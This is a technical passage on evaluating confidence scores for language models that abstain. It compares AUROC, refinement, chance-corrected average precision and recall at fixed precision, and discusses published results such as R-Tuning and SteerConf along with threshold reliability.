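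Refinement equals AUROC when no scores are tied. With ties, the two differ because the published formula for refinement counts a pair as misordered only if the wrong answer's score is strictly higher. A model that gives every answer 100 percent confidence therefore has a refinement of 1, the best possible value, but an AUROC of 0.5, because AUROC counts each tie as half. Refinement should also count ties as half when it is used for stated confidences or for agreement among a few samples.

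### Correcting average precision for chance

Refinement gives up AP's emphasis on the top of the ranking. A way to keep that emphasis is to subtract the chance level and rescale:

chance-corrected AP = (AP − AP₀) / (1 − AP₀)

AP₀ is the expected AP of a random ranking, so the corrected value is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. *When, Not How Much* (2026), which evaluates forecasting models on rare events, uses this correction and keeps negative values. The corrected value is 0.67 for the running example, 0.59 for Gu and Hopkins's 60 percent model and −0.55 for their 90 percent model. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure, the prediction rejection ratio, which rescales a different curve in the same way.

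Ties lower the chance level. If all ten answers in the running example had the same score, any threshold that let the model answer one question would let it answer all ten, and AP would be 0.6, not 0.686. *When, Not How Much* calculates AP₀ for the actual pattern of ties, so a constant score always gets a corrected AP of zero. It also corrects each stretch of data before averaging. Correcting before averaging also makes sense for several benchmarks, since each has its own chance level.

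The correction can't change which of two confidence scores on the same answers has the higher AP, provided neither has ties. It only enlarges the difference between them. At 90 percent accuracy on a long list, AP₀ is about 0.9, so a difference of 0.01 in AP becomes 0.10 after correction. This helps show how much of the possible improvement a method has achieved, but it enlarges random noise by the same factor.

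The correction matters more when accuracy differs, although it does not remove the effect of accuracy entirely. The reason is in how precision works. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, studies how precision depends on the ratio r of positive to negative cases. If a threshold gives a share t of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, then

precision = r × t / (r × t + f)

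Suppose a confidence threshold keeps 80 percent of a model's correct answers and 20 percent of its wrong ones. Precision is then 31 percent if the model's accuracy is 10 percent, 86 percent if it is 60 percent, and 97 percent if it is 90 percent, even though the confidence score separates correct from wrong answers equally well in all three cases.

The same thing happens at every threshold, so it affects AP too. For example, a confidence score might rank half of the correct answers above all other answers and order the rest at random. On a long list, the measures would be as follows.

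| Accuracy | AUROC | Chance AP | AP | Chance-corrected AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 60% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

AP rises by 0.37 between the top and bottom rows, and the corrected version rises by 0.13. The remaining rise comes from the block of correct answers at the top of the ranking, which is longer in a more accurate model. The wrong answers below that block enter when coverage is already high, so each one lowers precision less. AUROC does not change, which makes it the safer choice when the only question is whether one model's scores separate correct from wrong answers better than another's do.

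The corrected value also has no fixed minimum. With ten answers, a fully reversed ranking scores −0.79 at 60 percent accuracy and −1.73 at 90 percent, so a score of −0.55 can't be read as halfway to the worst.

### R-Tuning and the comparison of two fine-tuned models

An influential early use of AP for abstention mixes accuracy and ranking in this way. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) wanted to teach language models to admit when they did not know something. They asked a pre-trained model every question in a training set and split the questions by whether it answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on all the questions with their correct answers, adding after each answer a question about whether the model was sure. The reply they trained it to give was "I am sure" for the questions it had originally got right and "I am unsure" for the others.

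At test time, the model gives an answer and then completes the sentence about whether it is sure. Its confidence score is a weighted combination of the probability of that completion and the probability of the answer. The comparison model, "Vanilla", was fine-tuned on the same questions and correct answers, but without the statements about certainty.

The researchers used three models, OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, which are small and old by current standards. The questions came from ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The researchers trained the models on half of the subject areas in each dataset and tested them on both halves. AP is in percent.

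| Dataset | Subject areas | Model | R-Tuning | Vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Trained | 3B | 93.23 | 92.89 |
| | | 7B | 93.64 | 93.32 |
| | | 13B | 94.44 | 94.00 |
| ParaRel | New | 3B | 69.41 | 68.42 |
| | | 7B | 74.61 | 78.08 |
| | | 13B | 77.30 | 64.12 |
| MMLU | Trained | 3B | 24.96 | 24.19 |
| | | 7B | 59.05 | 58.16 |
| | | 13B | 68.87 | 51.93 |
| MMLU | New | 3B | 24.75 | 26.08 |
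| | | 7B | 68.69 | 66.38 |
| | | 13B | 77.41 | 67.38 |

R-Tuning has the higher AP in ten of the twelve comparisons. The clearest exception is the 7B model on new ParaRel subjects, where Vanilla leads by 3.5 points. Vanilla also leads with the 3B model on new MMLU subjects, but all four of the 3B model's MMLU figures are between 24 and 27 percent. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing every answer with random confidence scores would give an AP of about 25 percent. The simplest explanation is that the 3B model was mostly guessing, which left few known answers for its confidence scores to separate from guesses. If so, the differences of about one point are not evidence that either method is better.

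The largest gap on MMLU is much harder to interpret. On trained subjects, the 13B model has an AP of 68.87 percent with R-Tuning and 51.93 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. These are two different models that give different answers, and there are at least two ways to get such a gap:

- R-Tuning could have raised accuracy from 52 to 69 percent, with random confidence scores in both models.
- Accuracy could have been 52 percent in both models, with random scores in Vanilla and informative ones in R-Tuning. Ranking just a fifth of the correct answers above everything else, and the rest at random, would raise AP to about 68 percent.

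The higher AP probably reflects a mixture of better answers and confidence that better tracks which answers are right. Zhang, Diao and colleagues credit it to the model being confident about the right questions, and suggest that Vanilla may be miscalibrated, but AP alone can't separate this from better answers. Their description of the metric also overlooks accuracy. They write that AP is low when a model is highly confident about every answer, but a model that is 90 percent accurate and equally confident in every answer has an AP of 90 percent.

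A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of the ranking. For a variant called R-Tuning-U, the researchers asked the model each training question ten times and labelled the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure". They compared this variant with an ordinarily fine-tuned model that also answered each question ten times. That model gave its most common answer and used that answer's share of the ten as its confidence. The researchers then kept the second model's answers but replaced its confidence scores with R-Tuning-U's.

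For the 13B model on trained ParaRel subjects, R-Tuning-U had an AP of 95.39 percent and the voting model had 89.40 percent. Ranking the voting model's answers by R-Tuning-U's confidence, instead of by agreement among the ten samples, lowered the voting model's AP to 79.68 percent. The answers and their accuracy were the same under both rankings, so the whole drop comes from the ranking. Agreement ranked the answers better than R-Tuning-U's confidence did in ten of the twelve comparisons.

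This is evidence against the idea that R-Tuning-U became better in general at telling right answers from wrong ones. It may still judge its own answers well, since it was not trained to judge another model's. The researchers also report that R-Tuning-U answered more accurately than the voting model, so part of its lead in AP must have come from better answers.

There is also a slip in the formula for AP in the paper, which reads

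AP = Σ (R(k+1) − R(k)) × P(k), for k from 0 to n − 1

It multiplies each rise in recall by the precision one rank too early, before the answer that caused the rise is counted. The last term should be P(k+1). As printed, the formula also needs P(0), the precision of an empty set of answers, which is undefined. If P(0) is set to 1, the formula gives 0.877 for the running example instead of 0.897. On thousands of questions the difference would be tiny, and it doesn't affect how to read the table.

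A measure that mixes accuracy with ranking can be useful. Gu and Hopkins used the precision–recall area to tune a training method because it reflects both, and improving the ranking by making the answers worse would be undesirable. For methods that change the model, they recommend reporting the area together with refinement. An improvement in both suggests a better ranking, while an improvement in the area alone suggests better answers. In their experiments on six language classification tasks, the two measures largely agreed.

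### Correct answers or errors as the positive class

The chance level of AP is the error rate when errors are the positive class. At 90 percent accuracy, random scores give an AP of about 0.9 for correct answers and about 0.1 for errors.

Papers differ in whether they count correct answers or errors as positives. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, and *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) both use correct answers. Both prefer the area under the precision-recall curve to AUROC for the usual reason, that the classes are unbalanced. But if most answers are correct, using them as positives makes the chance level high and leaves little room between it and 1. Agnimo and colleagues, who compare 46 ways of measuring a model's uncertainty, use errors as positives and state the chance level alongside the definition.

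Other papers report both areas. In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) ask a model the same question under five instructions, ranging from "very cautious" to "very confident", and combine the stated confidences into one score. The main text mistakenly swaps the descriptions of the two areas, but the appendix defines them correctly and the results make clear which is which.

On an object-counting test, Llama 3 got 91.3 percent of the answers right, and its ordinary stated confidence had an AUROC of 50.0 percent, which is chance. The area under the precision-recall curve was also exactly at chance, which is the accuracy (91.3 percent) for correct answers and the error rate (8.7 percent) for errors. With SteerConf, accuracy was unchanged and AUROC rose to 87.6 percent. The area rose by 6.8 points for correct answers, to 98.1 percent, and by 40.3 points for errors, to 49.0 percent.

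In *STEP*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. Their method cuts off a model's written reasoning after each step and measures the probability the model then gives each answer option. The confidence score is the average probability of the final answer across steps, with more weight on later steps. They tested the method on four multiple-choice benchmarks, including Belebele, a reading comprehension test on which Qwen2.5-7B answered 89.89 percent of questions correctly.

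| Confidence score | AUROC | Area, correct answers | Area, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (approximate) | 50 | 89.9 | 10.1 |
| Entropy of the output | 55.39 | 91.04 | 12.04 |
| Share of steps favouring the final answer | 78.72 | 97.23 | 49.76 |
| STEP, later steps weighted | 84.16 | 97.45 | 46.54 |

Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words, has an area of 91 percent for correct answers, which is high but barely above chance. Its weakness is obvious from the area for errors, which is only 12 percent.

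Comparing the last two columns in points exaggerates the contrast between them. STEP's lead over entropy is 6.4 points for correct answers and 34.5 for errors. After correcting for chance, the scores are 0.75 against 0.11 for correct answers and 0.41 against 0.02 for errors, so STEP achieves more of the possible improvement over chance on correct answers. The choice of positive class can also change which method scores higher. STEP beats the simpler share of steps on AUROC and on correct answers but loses to it on errors.

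Yu and colleagues prefer the area for errors because, they argue, identifying errors is the more important task in practice. This area is easier to interpret when accuracy is high, but it doesn't solve the problem of comparing models, because its chance level rises as accuracy falls. In Yu and colleagues' MMLU results for STEP, the two areas move in opposite directions.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
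|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.60% | 61.13% |
| AUROC | 75.92% | 82.29% |
| Area, correct answers | 87.24% | 86.47% |
| The same, chance-corrected | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Area, errors | 56.82% | 74.84% |
| The same, chance-corrected | 0.39 | 0.59 |

Llama's confidence scores separate its correct and wrong answers better than Qwen's do, but Qwen has a slightly larger area under the precision-recall curve for correct answers because it gets more questions right. Llama has the higher AUROC and the larger area for errors, but some of its lead in the latter comes from making more mistakes. With entropy as the score, ranking the models by the area for errors gives the wrong order. Llama's area is 40.16 percent and Qwen's is 32.43 percent, even though Llama's AUROC is 49.84 percent, no better than chance, and Qwen's is 54.00 percent.

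This affects one of the conclusions in *SteerConf*. The method can choose its final answer by a rule based on the combined confidence or by a simple majority vote. With GPT-3.5, the area for errors averages 62.0 percent over seven datasets under the confidence rule and 53.9 percent under the vote, which Zhou and colleagues present as a significant advantage for the confidence rule. But the confidence rule also makes more mistakes, with an average accuracy of 61.4 percent against 66.8 percent for the vote, so its chance level for errors is 5.4 points higher. AUROC also favours the confidence rule, by 75.1 to 72.1 percent, so its ranking seems somewhat better, though by less than the 8.1-point gap in the area for errors suggests.

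## Recall at 90 percent precision: what a single operating point measures

Recall at 90 percent precision (R@P90) is the largest share of a model's correct answers that a system can give while at least 90 percent of the answers it gives are correct. Over all thresholds t,

R@P90 = max recall(t), subject to precision(t) ≥ 0.9

Average precision combines the whole ranking, whereas R@P90 depends on a single operating point, meaning one threshold and the precision and recall it produces. R@P90 suits an operator who has already decided how reliable the answers must be and wants to know how many of the correct ones the model will still give.

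R@P90 is the highest recall at any rank where precision is at least 90 percent. In the running example, C C C W C C W C W W, only ranks 1 to 3 reach that precision, so R@P90 is 3/6, or 50 percent, at a coverage of 30 percent.

A precision of 90 percent allows one wrong answer for every nine correct ones. The running example has only six correct answers, so any error brings precision below 90 percent, and R@P90 is the share of correct answers that rank above the first wrong one. On a list of thousands of answers, a system can give hundreds of wrong ones and still meet the target.

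The two neighbour swaps that raised average precision have very different effects here.

| Ranking | AP | Recall at 85% precision | R@P90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C C C W C C W C W W (original) | 0.897 | 50% | 50% |
| C C C C W C W C W W (ranks 4 and 5 swapped) | 0.931 | 67% | 67% |
| C C C W C C C W W W (ranks 7 and 8 swapped) | 0.915 | 100% | 50% |

Only the upper swap changes R@P90, because it moves the first error down one rank. The lower swap raises precision at rank 7 to 6/7, or 86 percent, which is still below the 90 percent target. If the target were 85 percent, the lower swap would double recall.

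R@P90 does not depend on the order of the answers above the threshold. The order below it matters only if a change there lets a larger set of answers reach 90 percent precision. If a system gives 700 answers above the threshold, an error at rank 1 counts the same as one at rank 700.

### The largest set that meets the target

Because precision can rise again as a system lets in more answers, a ranking can drop below the target and climb back above it.

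With a precision target of 80 percent, the running example falls below the target at rank 4 and meets it again at ranks 5 and 6. A search that starts at the top and stops at the first failure would report a recall of 50 percent. The largest set that meets the target is the top six answers, with a recall of 83 percent. R@P90 is defined on the largest set, so a program has to check every threshold or start from the bottom of the list.

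*Recall At Fixed Precision*, a documentation page for the widely used Python library TorchMetrics, has an example with a required precision of 50 percent. Four items have scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0, and only the middle two are positive. As the threshold falls to include each item in turn, precision is 0, 50, 67 and then 50 percent. Stopping at the first threshold that misses the required precision would give a recall of 0, while the function correctly returns 1, which is the largest difference possible.

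Two thresholds reach full recall in that example, 0.5 and 0, and the function returns 0.5, which leaves out the last wrong item. *SIRF* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on content moderation, defines the metric by the smallest threshold that meets the target, so it would pick 0 and include the wrong item. Recall is the same either way, but users see one more error at 0, so it helps to report the coverage and actual precision at the chosen threshold.

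Some software checks only a fixed grid of thresholds. *metric_recall_at_precision*, a function in keras3, the R version of the Keras library, by default uses 200 thresholds spaced evenly from 0 to 1, about 0.005 apart. If all of a model's confidence scores lie between 0.996 and 0.9999, each of these thresholds accepts either all the answers or none, however well the scores rank them. TorchMetrics checks every distinct score unless the user asks for a grid to save memory.

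### Coverage at a target accuracy

Many papers report coverage at the operating point instead of recall. Rearranging the identity that links the four quantities gives

coverage = recall × accuracy / precision

For the running example this is 0.5 × 0.6 / 1, or 30 percent. The formula uses the precision actually reached, which is 100 percent here; using the target of 0.9 instead would give 33 percent. On a long list with few tied scores, the precision reached is usually close to the target, unless the system can give every answer and still exceed the target.

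*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) used a measure of this kind, C@80, which is the maximum coverage at which at least 80 percent of the given answers are correct. The paper also describes C@80 as the fraction of questions that the system can "answer correctly", but that fraction is smaller. A system with a C@80 of 45 percent answers about 36 percent of all questions correctly.

The researchers tested Google's PaLM model on unambiguous questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The table compares two of their confidence scores. "Repetition" is the share of ten sampled answers that match the model's main answer, and "verification" is a form of P(True). The last column gives approximate recall, calculated by assuming a precision of exactly 80 percent.

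| Questions | Score | Accuracy | AUROC | C@80 | Approximate recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Repetition | 51.7% | 0.830 | 45.4% | 70% |
| Natural Questions | Verification | 51.7% | 0.712 | 9.0% | 14% |
| TriviaQA | Repetition | 72.5% | 0.844 | 88.1% | 97% |
| TriviaQA | Verification | 72.5% | 0.740 | 81.8% | 90% |

Verification separates correct from wrong answers about equally well on both sets of questions, with AUROCs of 0.712 and 0.740, but its C@80 is 9.0 percent on Natural Questions and 81.8 percent on TriviaQA. Most of this gap probably comes from lower accuracy on Natural Questions. To reach 80 percent precision by withholding only wrong answers, a system would have to withhold 35 percent of its answers on Natural Questions but only 9 percent on TriviaQA.

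A more accurate model can therefore have a higher C@80 even if its scores rank its answers less well. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions, had an accuracy of 65.8 percent on Natural Questions. The AUROC of the repetition score fell to 0.797, but C@80 rose to 71.2 percent.

Accuracy also caps C@80, at 65 percent for PaLM on Natural Questions and 91 percent on TriviaQA. Recall can always reach 100 percent in principle, so it is easier to read as a share of what was possible. Coverage is more useful for planning how many questions to pass to human staff. Accuracy affects both measures, and the verification score's approximate recall still goes from 14 to 90 percent.

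Researchers choose the target. The C@80 researchers picked 80 percent with "user-facing systems in mind". Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023) set lower targets for harder datasets in *ASPEST*, a method that asks people to label a few examples to improve abstention. That keeps the results away from 0 and 100 percent, but a coverage of 60 percent on one dataset is then not comparable with 60 percent on another. Partly for this reason, they used an area over all levels of coverage for their main comparison.

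### Two models, two targets

Wu and colleagues' results show how much a comparison between models can depend on the precision target. Their models sorted accounts on a Chinese social platform into risky, benign and borderline. They took two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model, trained one of them, SIRF, on texts about the platform's rules, and then trained both on the same labelled accounts. Recall here is the share of all accounts in a category that the model both labels correctly and scores above the threshold, so an account the model mislabels counts against recall at every threshold.

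| Category | Precision target | Recall without rule training | Recall of SIRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 90% | 83.4% | 84.7% |
| Risky | 95% | 56.2% | 71.3% |
| Benign | 85% | 59.1% | 68.2% |
| Benign | 90% | 46.8% | 54.5% |
| Benign | 95% | 27.3% | 20.1% |

For risky accounts, the two models have almost the same recall at 90 percent precision but differ by 15 points at 95 percent. For benign accounts, SIRF has higher recall at 90 percent precision but lower recall at 95 percent. A reader who saw only the figures at 95 percent would conclude that SIRF is worse at recognising benign accounts, but the platform releases these accounts at a precision between 85 and 90 percent, where SIRF is better.

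Wu and colleagues call the metric a "step quantity" because a few accounts near the threshold can change it a lot. They therefore also rely on the whole range of precision targets. This seems right for any comparison of models, since measuring recall at three or four targets takes no more grading than measuring it at one.

### How the result reaches 100 percent or zero

If a model's accuracy is at least 90 percent, its R@P90 is 100 percent with any confidence score, because the system can give every answer and still meet the precision target. Gu and Hopkins's model with 90 percent accuracy ranked its only error third out of ten, so its AUROC is 0.22, but its R@P90 is 100 percent. Llama 3 also has an R@P90 of 100 percent on the object-counting test in *SteerConf*, both with the stated confidence, which ranked answers no better than chance, and with the improved score.

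A model with accuracy just below 90 percent can meet the target easily. If it answers 890 of 1,000 questions correctly, it needs to withhold only 12 of its 110 wrong answers to reach 90 percent precision while still giving every correct answer. When models are this accurate, a benchmark needs a stricter target, such as 95 or 99 percent, to distinguish good confidence scores from poor ones.

A second test of Wu and colleagues' models, on about 200 accounts from each of 24 detailed categories, gave a similar result. Each of the five models had the same recall for risky accounts at 90 percent precision as at 95 percent (79.5 percent for SIRF), and Wu and colleagues conclude that the precision limit had no effect in this test. This is probably because nearly all the categories counted as risky, so even a careless "risky" label was usually right.

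A small number of confident errors can reduce R@P90 to zero. Each error at the top of the list must be followed by nine correct answers before precision recovers to 90 percent. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and its ranking is perfect except for some wrong answers above all the correct ones. With 66 of these errors, precision still reaches 90 percent by the time all 600 correct answers are included, so R@P90 is 100 percent. With one more, precision never reaches 90 percent and R@P90 is zero.

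| Wrong answers at the top | AUROC | AP | R@P90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 0.835 | 0.746 | 100% |
| 67 | 0.833 | 0.744 | 0% |

With 66 errors ranked above all 600 correct answers, precision reaches 600/666, or 90.1 percent, when the last correct answer is included, so recall at 90 percent precision is 100 percent. With 67 errors, precision peaks at 600/667, or 89.96 percent, so no threshold meets the target and recall is recorded as zero. Real rankings spread their errors more widely, and one more error rarely changes recall this much, but zeros do occur. For borderline accounts in the main test, two of the larger models, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.4, had recalls of 0.0 and 0.4 percent at 90 percent precision. The test contained 250 borderline accounts, so 0.4 percent is a single account.

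### When no threshold meets the target

If precision never reaches 90 percent, the maximum in the definition is over an empty set, so the reported value has to be set by convention. It is usually zero, as in keras3, which returns a recall of 0.0. *ASPEST* assigns an infinitely high threshold a coverage of 0 and an accuracy of 1, so withholding every answer always meets the target and the maximum always exists.

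When no threshold reaches the required precision, TorchMetrics returns a recall of 0 and a threshold of 1,000,000, which no probability can pass. In one of its examples, it returns the same values for a category with no positive items, where recall is 0/0 and therefore undefined. A model that got nothing right would produce the same output as one whose correct answers rank just below a few confident errors.

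*Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (2025) fixes recall instead of precision, measuring the false positive rate when a confidence score catches at least 90 percent of errors. Some scores can reach 90 percent only by flagging every response. The paper has a more informative rule for these cases. It reports a false positive rate of 1, the worst value, and adds the highest recall that the score reaches without flagging everything.

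In the paper's results on school mathematics problems, also reporting the maximum recall distinguishes a nearly adequate score from a nearly useless one with the same false positive rate. GPT-4.1-mini, judging whole solutions, had a false positive rate of 1, an AUROC of 0.880 and a maximum recall of 0.81. The answering model's own stated confidence also had a false positive rate of 1, but its AUROC was 0.556 and its maximum recall was 0.13.

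The equivalent for R@P90 is to report zero along with the highest precision that any threshold reaches. The result for the ranking W C C C C C C W W W would then be "0 percent, maximum precision 86 percent at 70 percent coverage". Coverage belongs in the report because high precision on a handful of answers can easily be luck.

### A fact-extraction pipeline

*Every Edge Needs a Quote* (Duran, Tobler and Vallières, 2026) applies the metric to a system for collecting facts about healthcare software, developed with a marketplace that helps hospitals compare products. Language models read web pages and propose relations, such as "this hospital uses this product", each with a supporting quotation. Five model calls then vote on nine criteria to decide which relations to keep.

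This fixed rule has only one operating point. To get others, the researchers combined 22 recorded signals, including the votes, into a confidence score. They tested the score on 6,428 proposed relations, of which 4,813 were correct according to labels that one model drafted and another re-checked.

| Target precision | Recall | Relations kept |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.002 | 12 |
| 98% | 0.27 | 1,305 |
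| 96% | 0.45 | 2,258 |
| 95% | 0.72 | 3,623 |
| 93% | 0.84 | 4,359 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 4,792 |

Recall at 90 percent precision (R@P90) is 0.90, and recall at 95 percent precision is 0.72. On the same data, the fixed rule had a recall of 0.63 at a precision of 0.94, while the score reached a recall of about 0.77 at the same precision. Recall changes unevenly with the precision target. Lowering the target from 96 to 95 percent adds 1,365 relations. At 99 percent, almost no relations remain, because some wrong relations have exactly the same signals as correct ones.

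Recall here is computed only over the relations that the extraction step proposed, so relations it missed do not lower R@P90. A buyer who wants a complete list of a product's customers needs a separate measure of what that step missed.

### The average answer and the last one admitted

A precision target limits the average error rate of the answers given. It sets no limit for any single answer, and the last answers to get in can be much worse than the target suggests. The table above allows a rough check, if precision was exactly on target at each step:

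- the top 3,623 relations are 95 percent correct;
- the next 736 are about 83 percent correct;
- the last 433 are about 60 percent correct.

Together they average 90 percent. The last 433 relations get in because the relations above them are better than the target requires.

Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions, and 500 of its answers are 98 percent likely to be correct, 300 are 70 percent likely and 200 are 20 percent likely. Its confidence score ranks the three groups correctly but doesn't separate the answers within a group. The expected number of correct answers is 490 + 210 + 40 = 740.

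The 500 best answers contain 10 errors. A precision of 90 percent would allow 50, which leaves 40 to spare. Each answer from the 70 percent group adds 0.3 expected errors and raises the allowance by 0.1, so it uses up 0.2 of the spare errors. The system can therefore add 40/0.2 = 200 of these answers. It then gives 700 answers, 630 of them correct, for a precision of exactly 90 percent and a recall of 630/740, or 85 percent.

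Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, an abstention has a penalty of 0.1 and a correct answer has none. Under Chow's rule, which goes back to work on character recognition in 1957, a system answers only if the expected penalty for answering is no higher than the penalty for abstaining. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, state the rule for general penalties. Here, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the system should give it when p is at least 0.9. It therefore gives the answers in the 98 percent group and abstains on all the others.

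| | Threshold behind R@P90 | Chow's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Given from the 98% group | 500 | 500 |
| Given from the 70% group | 200 | 0 |
| Given from the 20% group | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | 90% | 98% |
| Recall | 85% | 66% |
| Cost of errors | 70 | 10 |
| Cost of abstentions | 30 | 50 |
| Total cost | 100 | 60 |

Both columns' rules use 0.9, but with different meanings. R@P90 requires the given answers to be 90 percent correct on average, while Chow's rule with these penalties requires each answer to be at least 90 percent likely to be correct. The 200 extra answers given under R@P90 add 60 in error penalties and save 20 in abstention penalties, so that policy has higher recall but also a higher total penalty.

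A precision target can also be too strict. If the penalty for an abstention is 0.5, a system following Chow's rule gives all 300 answers in the 70 percent group, for a total penalty of 200. Precision falls to 87.5 percent, so a 90 percent target would rule out this policy and hold the system to the one in the left-hand column, which now has a total penalty of 220.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three ways of stating the problem: put a cost on each abstention, maximise coverage under a limit on the error rate, or minimise the error rate at a required coverage. When the true probabilities are known, the same kind of rule is optimal for all three. The system answers if its chance of error is below a cutoff and abstains if it is above. Costs and precision targets therefore require the same ranking of questions by chance of error and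 differ only in where they place the cutoff.

If an error has a penalty of 1 and abstaining has a smaller one, the cutoff on the probability of error equals the penalty for abstaining. If the error rate is limited instead, Franc and colleagues prove that the cutoff is at or above the limit, and that the system may have to choose at random which answers exactly at the cutoff to accept. In the example, the limit is 0.1 but the cutoff is 0.3, the error rate of the 70 percent group. The system accepts two thirds of that group at random, so it can accept one answer and reject another that is equally likely to be wrong.

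The example's precision target thus amounts to a penalty of 0.3 per abstention, three times the stated penalty. Zhang and colleagues make a related point about single scores for models that abstain. Accuracy over all questions counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer, while the share of questions answered wrongly counts it the same as a correct one. With a precision target, the implied penalty also depends on which other questions are in the pool.

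Adding 500 more answers from the 98 percent group doubles the spare errors to 80. Admitting all 300 answers from the 70 percent group uses 60 of them, and the remaining 20 leave room for 28 answers from the 20 percent group. The system would now give these 28 answers, each of which is probably wrong, only because users asked more easy questions. Chow's rule would treat the original answers as before.

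### When a precision target is the right requirement

A precision target is the right requirement when the promise is about the answers as a group. A data supplier's contract may allow at most one wrong record in ten, or a hospital may approve a tool only if its error rate stays below a stated limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) takes the view that users should be able to specify how reliable the returned answers must be. Its method accepts as many answers as it can while keeping an upper bound on their error rate, estimated from graded examples, within the limit. R@P90 measures how much recall a confidence score achieves under such a condition.

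A precision target is also useful when nobody can state the costs. Franc and colleagues note that the costs of an error and an abstention may be in different units. In content moderation, a wrong penalty harms an innocent user and a missed case leaves a hazard in place, and there is no obvious way to measure both harms on one scale. A platform can still decide that 95 percent of its automatic penalties must be justified. Chow's rule also needs trustworthy probabilities, whereas a precision target needs only a ranking and a sample of graded answers.

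The case is weaker when each error causes harm on its own. Duran and colleagues write that a wrongly listed customer is worse than a missing one, since it can mislead a buyer and links a hospital to a product it may not use. That harm doesn't depend on the accuracy of the other entries in the catalogue, which is an argument for judging each relation by its own chance of being wrong. At a 90 percent target, the last 433 relations would add about 260 true entries and about 170 false ones. They suggest sending relations below the chosen threshold to human reviewers, but have not validated any threshold for publishing without review.

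An operator who must use a precision target can guard against this by also checking the precision of the last few hundred answers admitted. In the 1,000-answer example, 70 percent of the last 200 are correct. If that is too low, the operator can stop at the first 500 answers, which also meet the 90 percent target.

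## Whether a 90 percent threshold holds on new questions

Recall at 90 percent precision (R@P90) is measured at the best threshold for one particular test set. The evaluator chooses that threshold after grading every answer, but an operator has to choose one in advance and learns only later, if ever, which answers were right. A system can therefore have a high R@P90 on a benchmark even though more than 10 percent of the answers it gives users are wrong, either because the threshold reached 90 percent precision on the benchmark partly by chance or because users ask different questions.

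A fair test of a threshold takes two sets of graded answers. The evaluator chooses the threshold on one, usually called the calibration set, and measures precision and recall on the other. (The name has nothing to do with whether stated confidence matches accuracy.)

### The luck in the best threshold

Suppose a model gets 85 percent of its questions right and its confidence scores are random. In the long run, precision is then 85 percent at every threshold, and the true R@P90 is zero. On a finite test set, though, the 20 most confident answers reach at least 90 percent precision 40 percent of the time. The top 50 do so 22 percent of the time, and the top 100 do so 10 percent of the time.

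R@P90 is the recall of the largest of these sets that reaches 90 percent precision, even if no other set does. On 1,000 questions with 850 correct answers, a score that carries no information would get an R@P90 of at least 90/850, or 11 percent, if its top 100 answers happened to reach that precision. The effect is much smaller with a useful score and thousands of answers, but the chosen threshold is still the lowest one at which the test set happened to meet the target.

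Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, found a similar upward bias in a method that draws the curve through only the most favourable points. The method overestimated the area under the curve even with 10,000 examples, and they compare using it to using the test set during training.

### How many graded answers it takes

If 90 of 100 accepted answers are correct, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true precision runs from about 82 to 95 percent. If 900 of 1,000 are correct, it runs from about 88 to 92 percent. In the running example, R@P90 is computed from only three accepted answers, all correct, which is compatible with a true precision as low as 37 percent.

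To certify a precision of 90 percent at one preset threshold, the evaluator assumes that the true precision is exactly 90 percent and calculates the probability of seeing no more errors than the sample contains. The threshold passes if this probability is below 5 percent. With no errors among n accepted answers, the probability is 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2 percent for 28 answers and 4.7 percent for 29, so 29 answers without an error are enough. Among 100 accepted answers, the probability is 2.4 percent for 4 or fewer errors and 5.8 percent for 5 or fewer, so at most 4 errors are allowed.

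| Accepted answers graded | Most errors allowed | Chance of passing if true precision is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% |
| 100 | 4 | 44% |
| 300 | 21 | about 95% |
| 1,000 | 84 | over 99% |

With a small sample, the main risk is rejecting a good system. A system whose answers are right 95 percent of the time will fail the 100-answer test more often than it passes. The counts include only accepted answers, so a system that answers one question in ten needs about 290 graded questions to get 29 accepted answers.

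### Intervals for recall and average precision

Recall at a threshold fixed in advance is an ordinary proportion. If a system gives 480 of a model's 600 correct answers and withholds the rest, recall is 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 77 to 83 percent. An interval for R@P90 is harder to calculate because a new sample would also change the threshold. The bootstrap accounts for this by drawing answers from the test set at random, with replacement, to make a new set of the original size. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, finds the threshold again for each set, and takes the middle 95 percent of the resulting recall values as the interval. This shows how unstable R@P90 is but does not remove its optimistic bias, because each threshold is still chosen with the same labels used to measure recall.

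For average precision (AP), Boyd and colleagues recommend two formulas that need no resampling. The binomial interval treats AP as if it were a proportion of the M correct answers:

AP ± 1.96 × √(AP × (1 − AP) / M)

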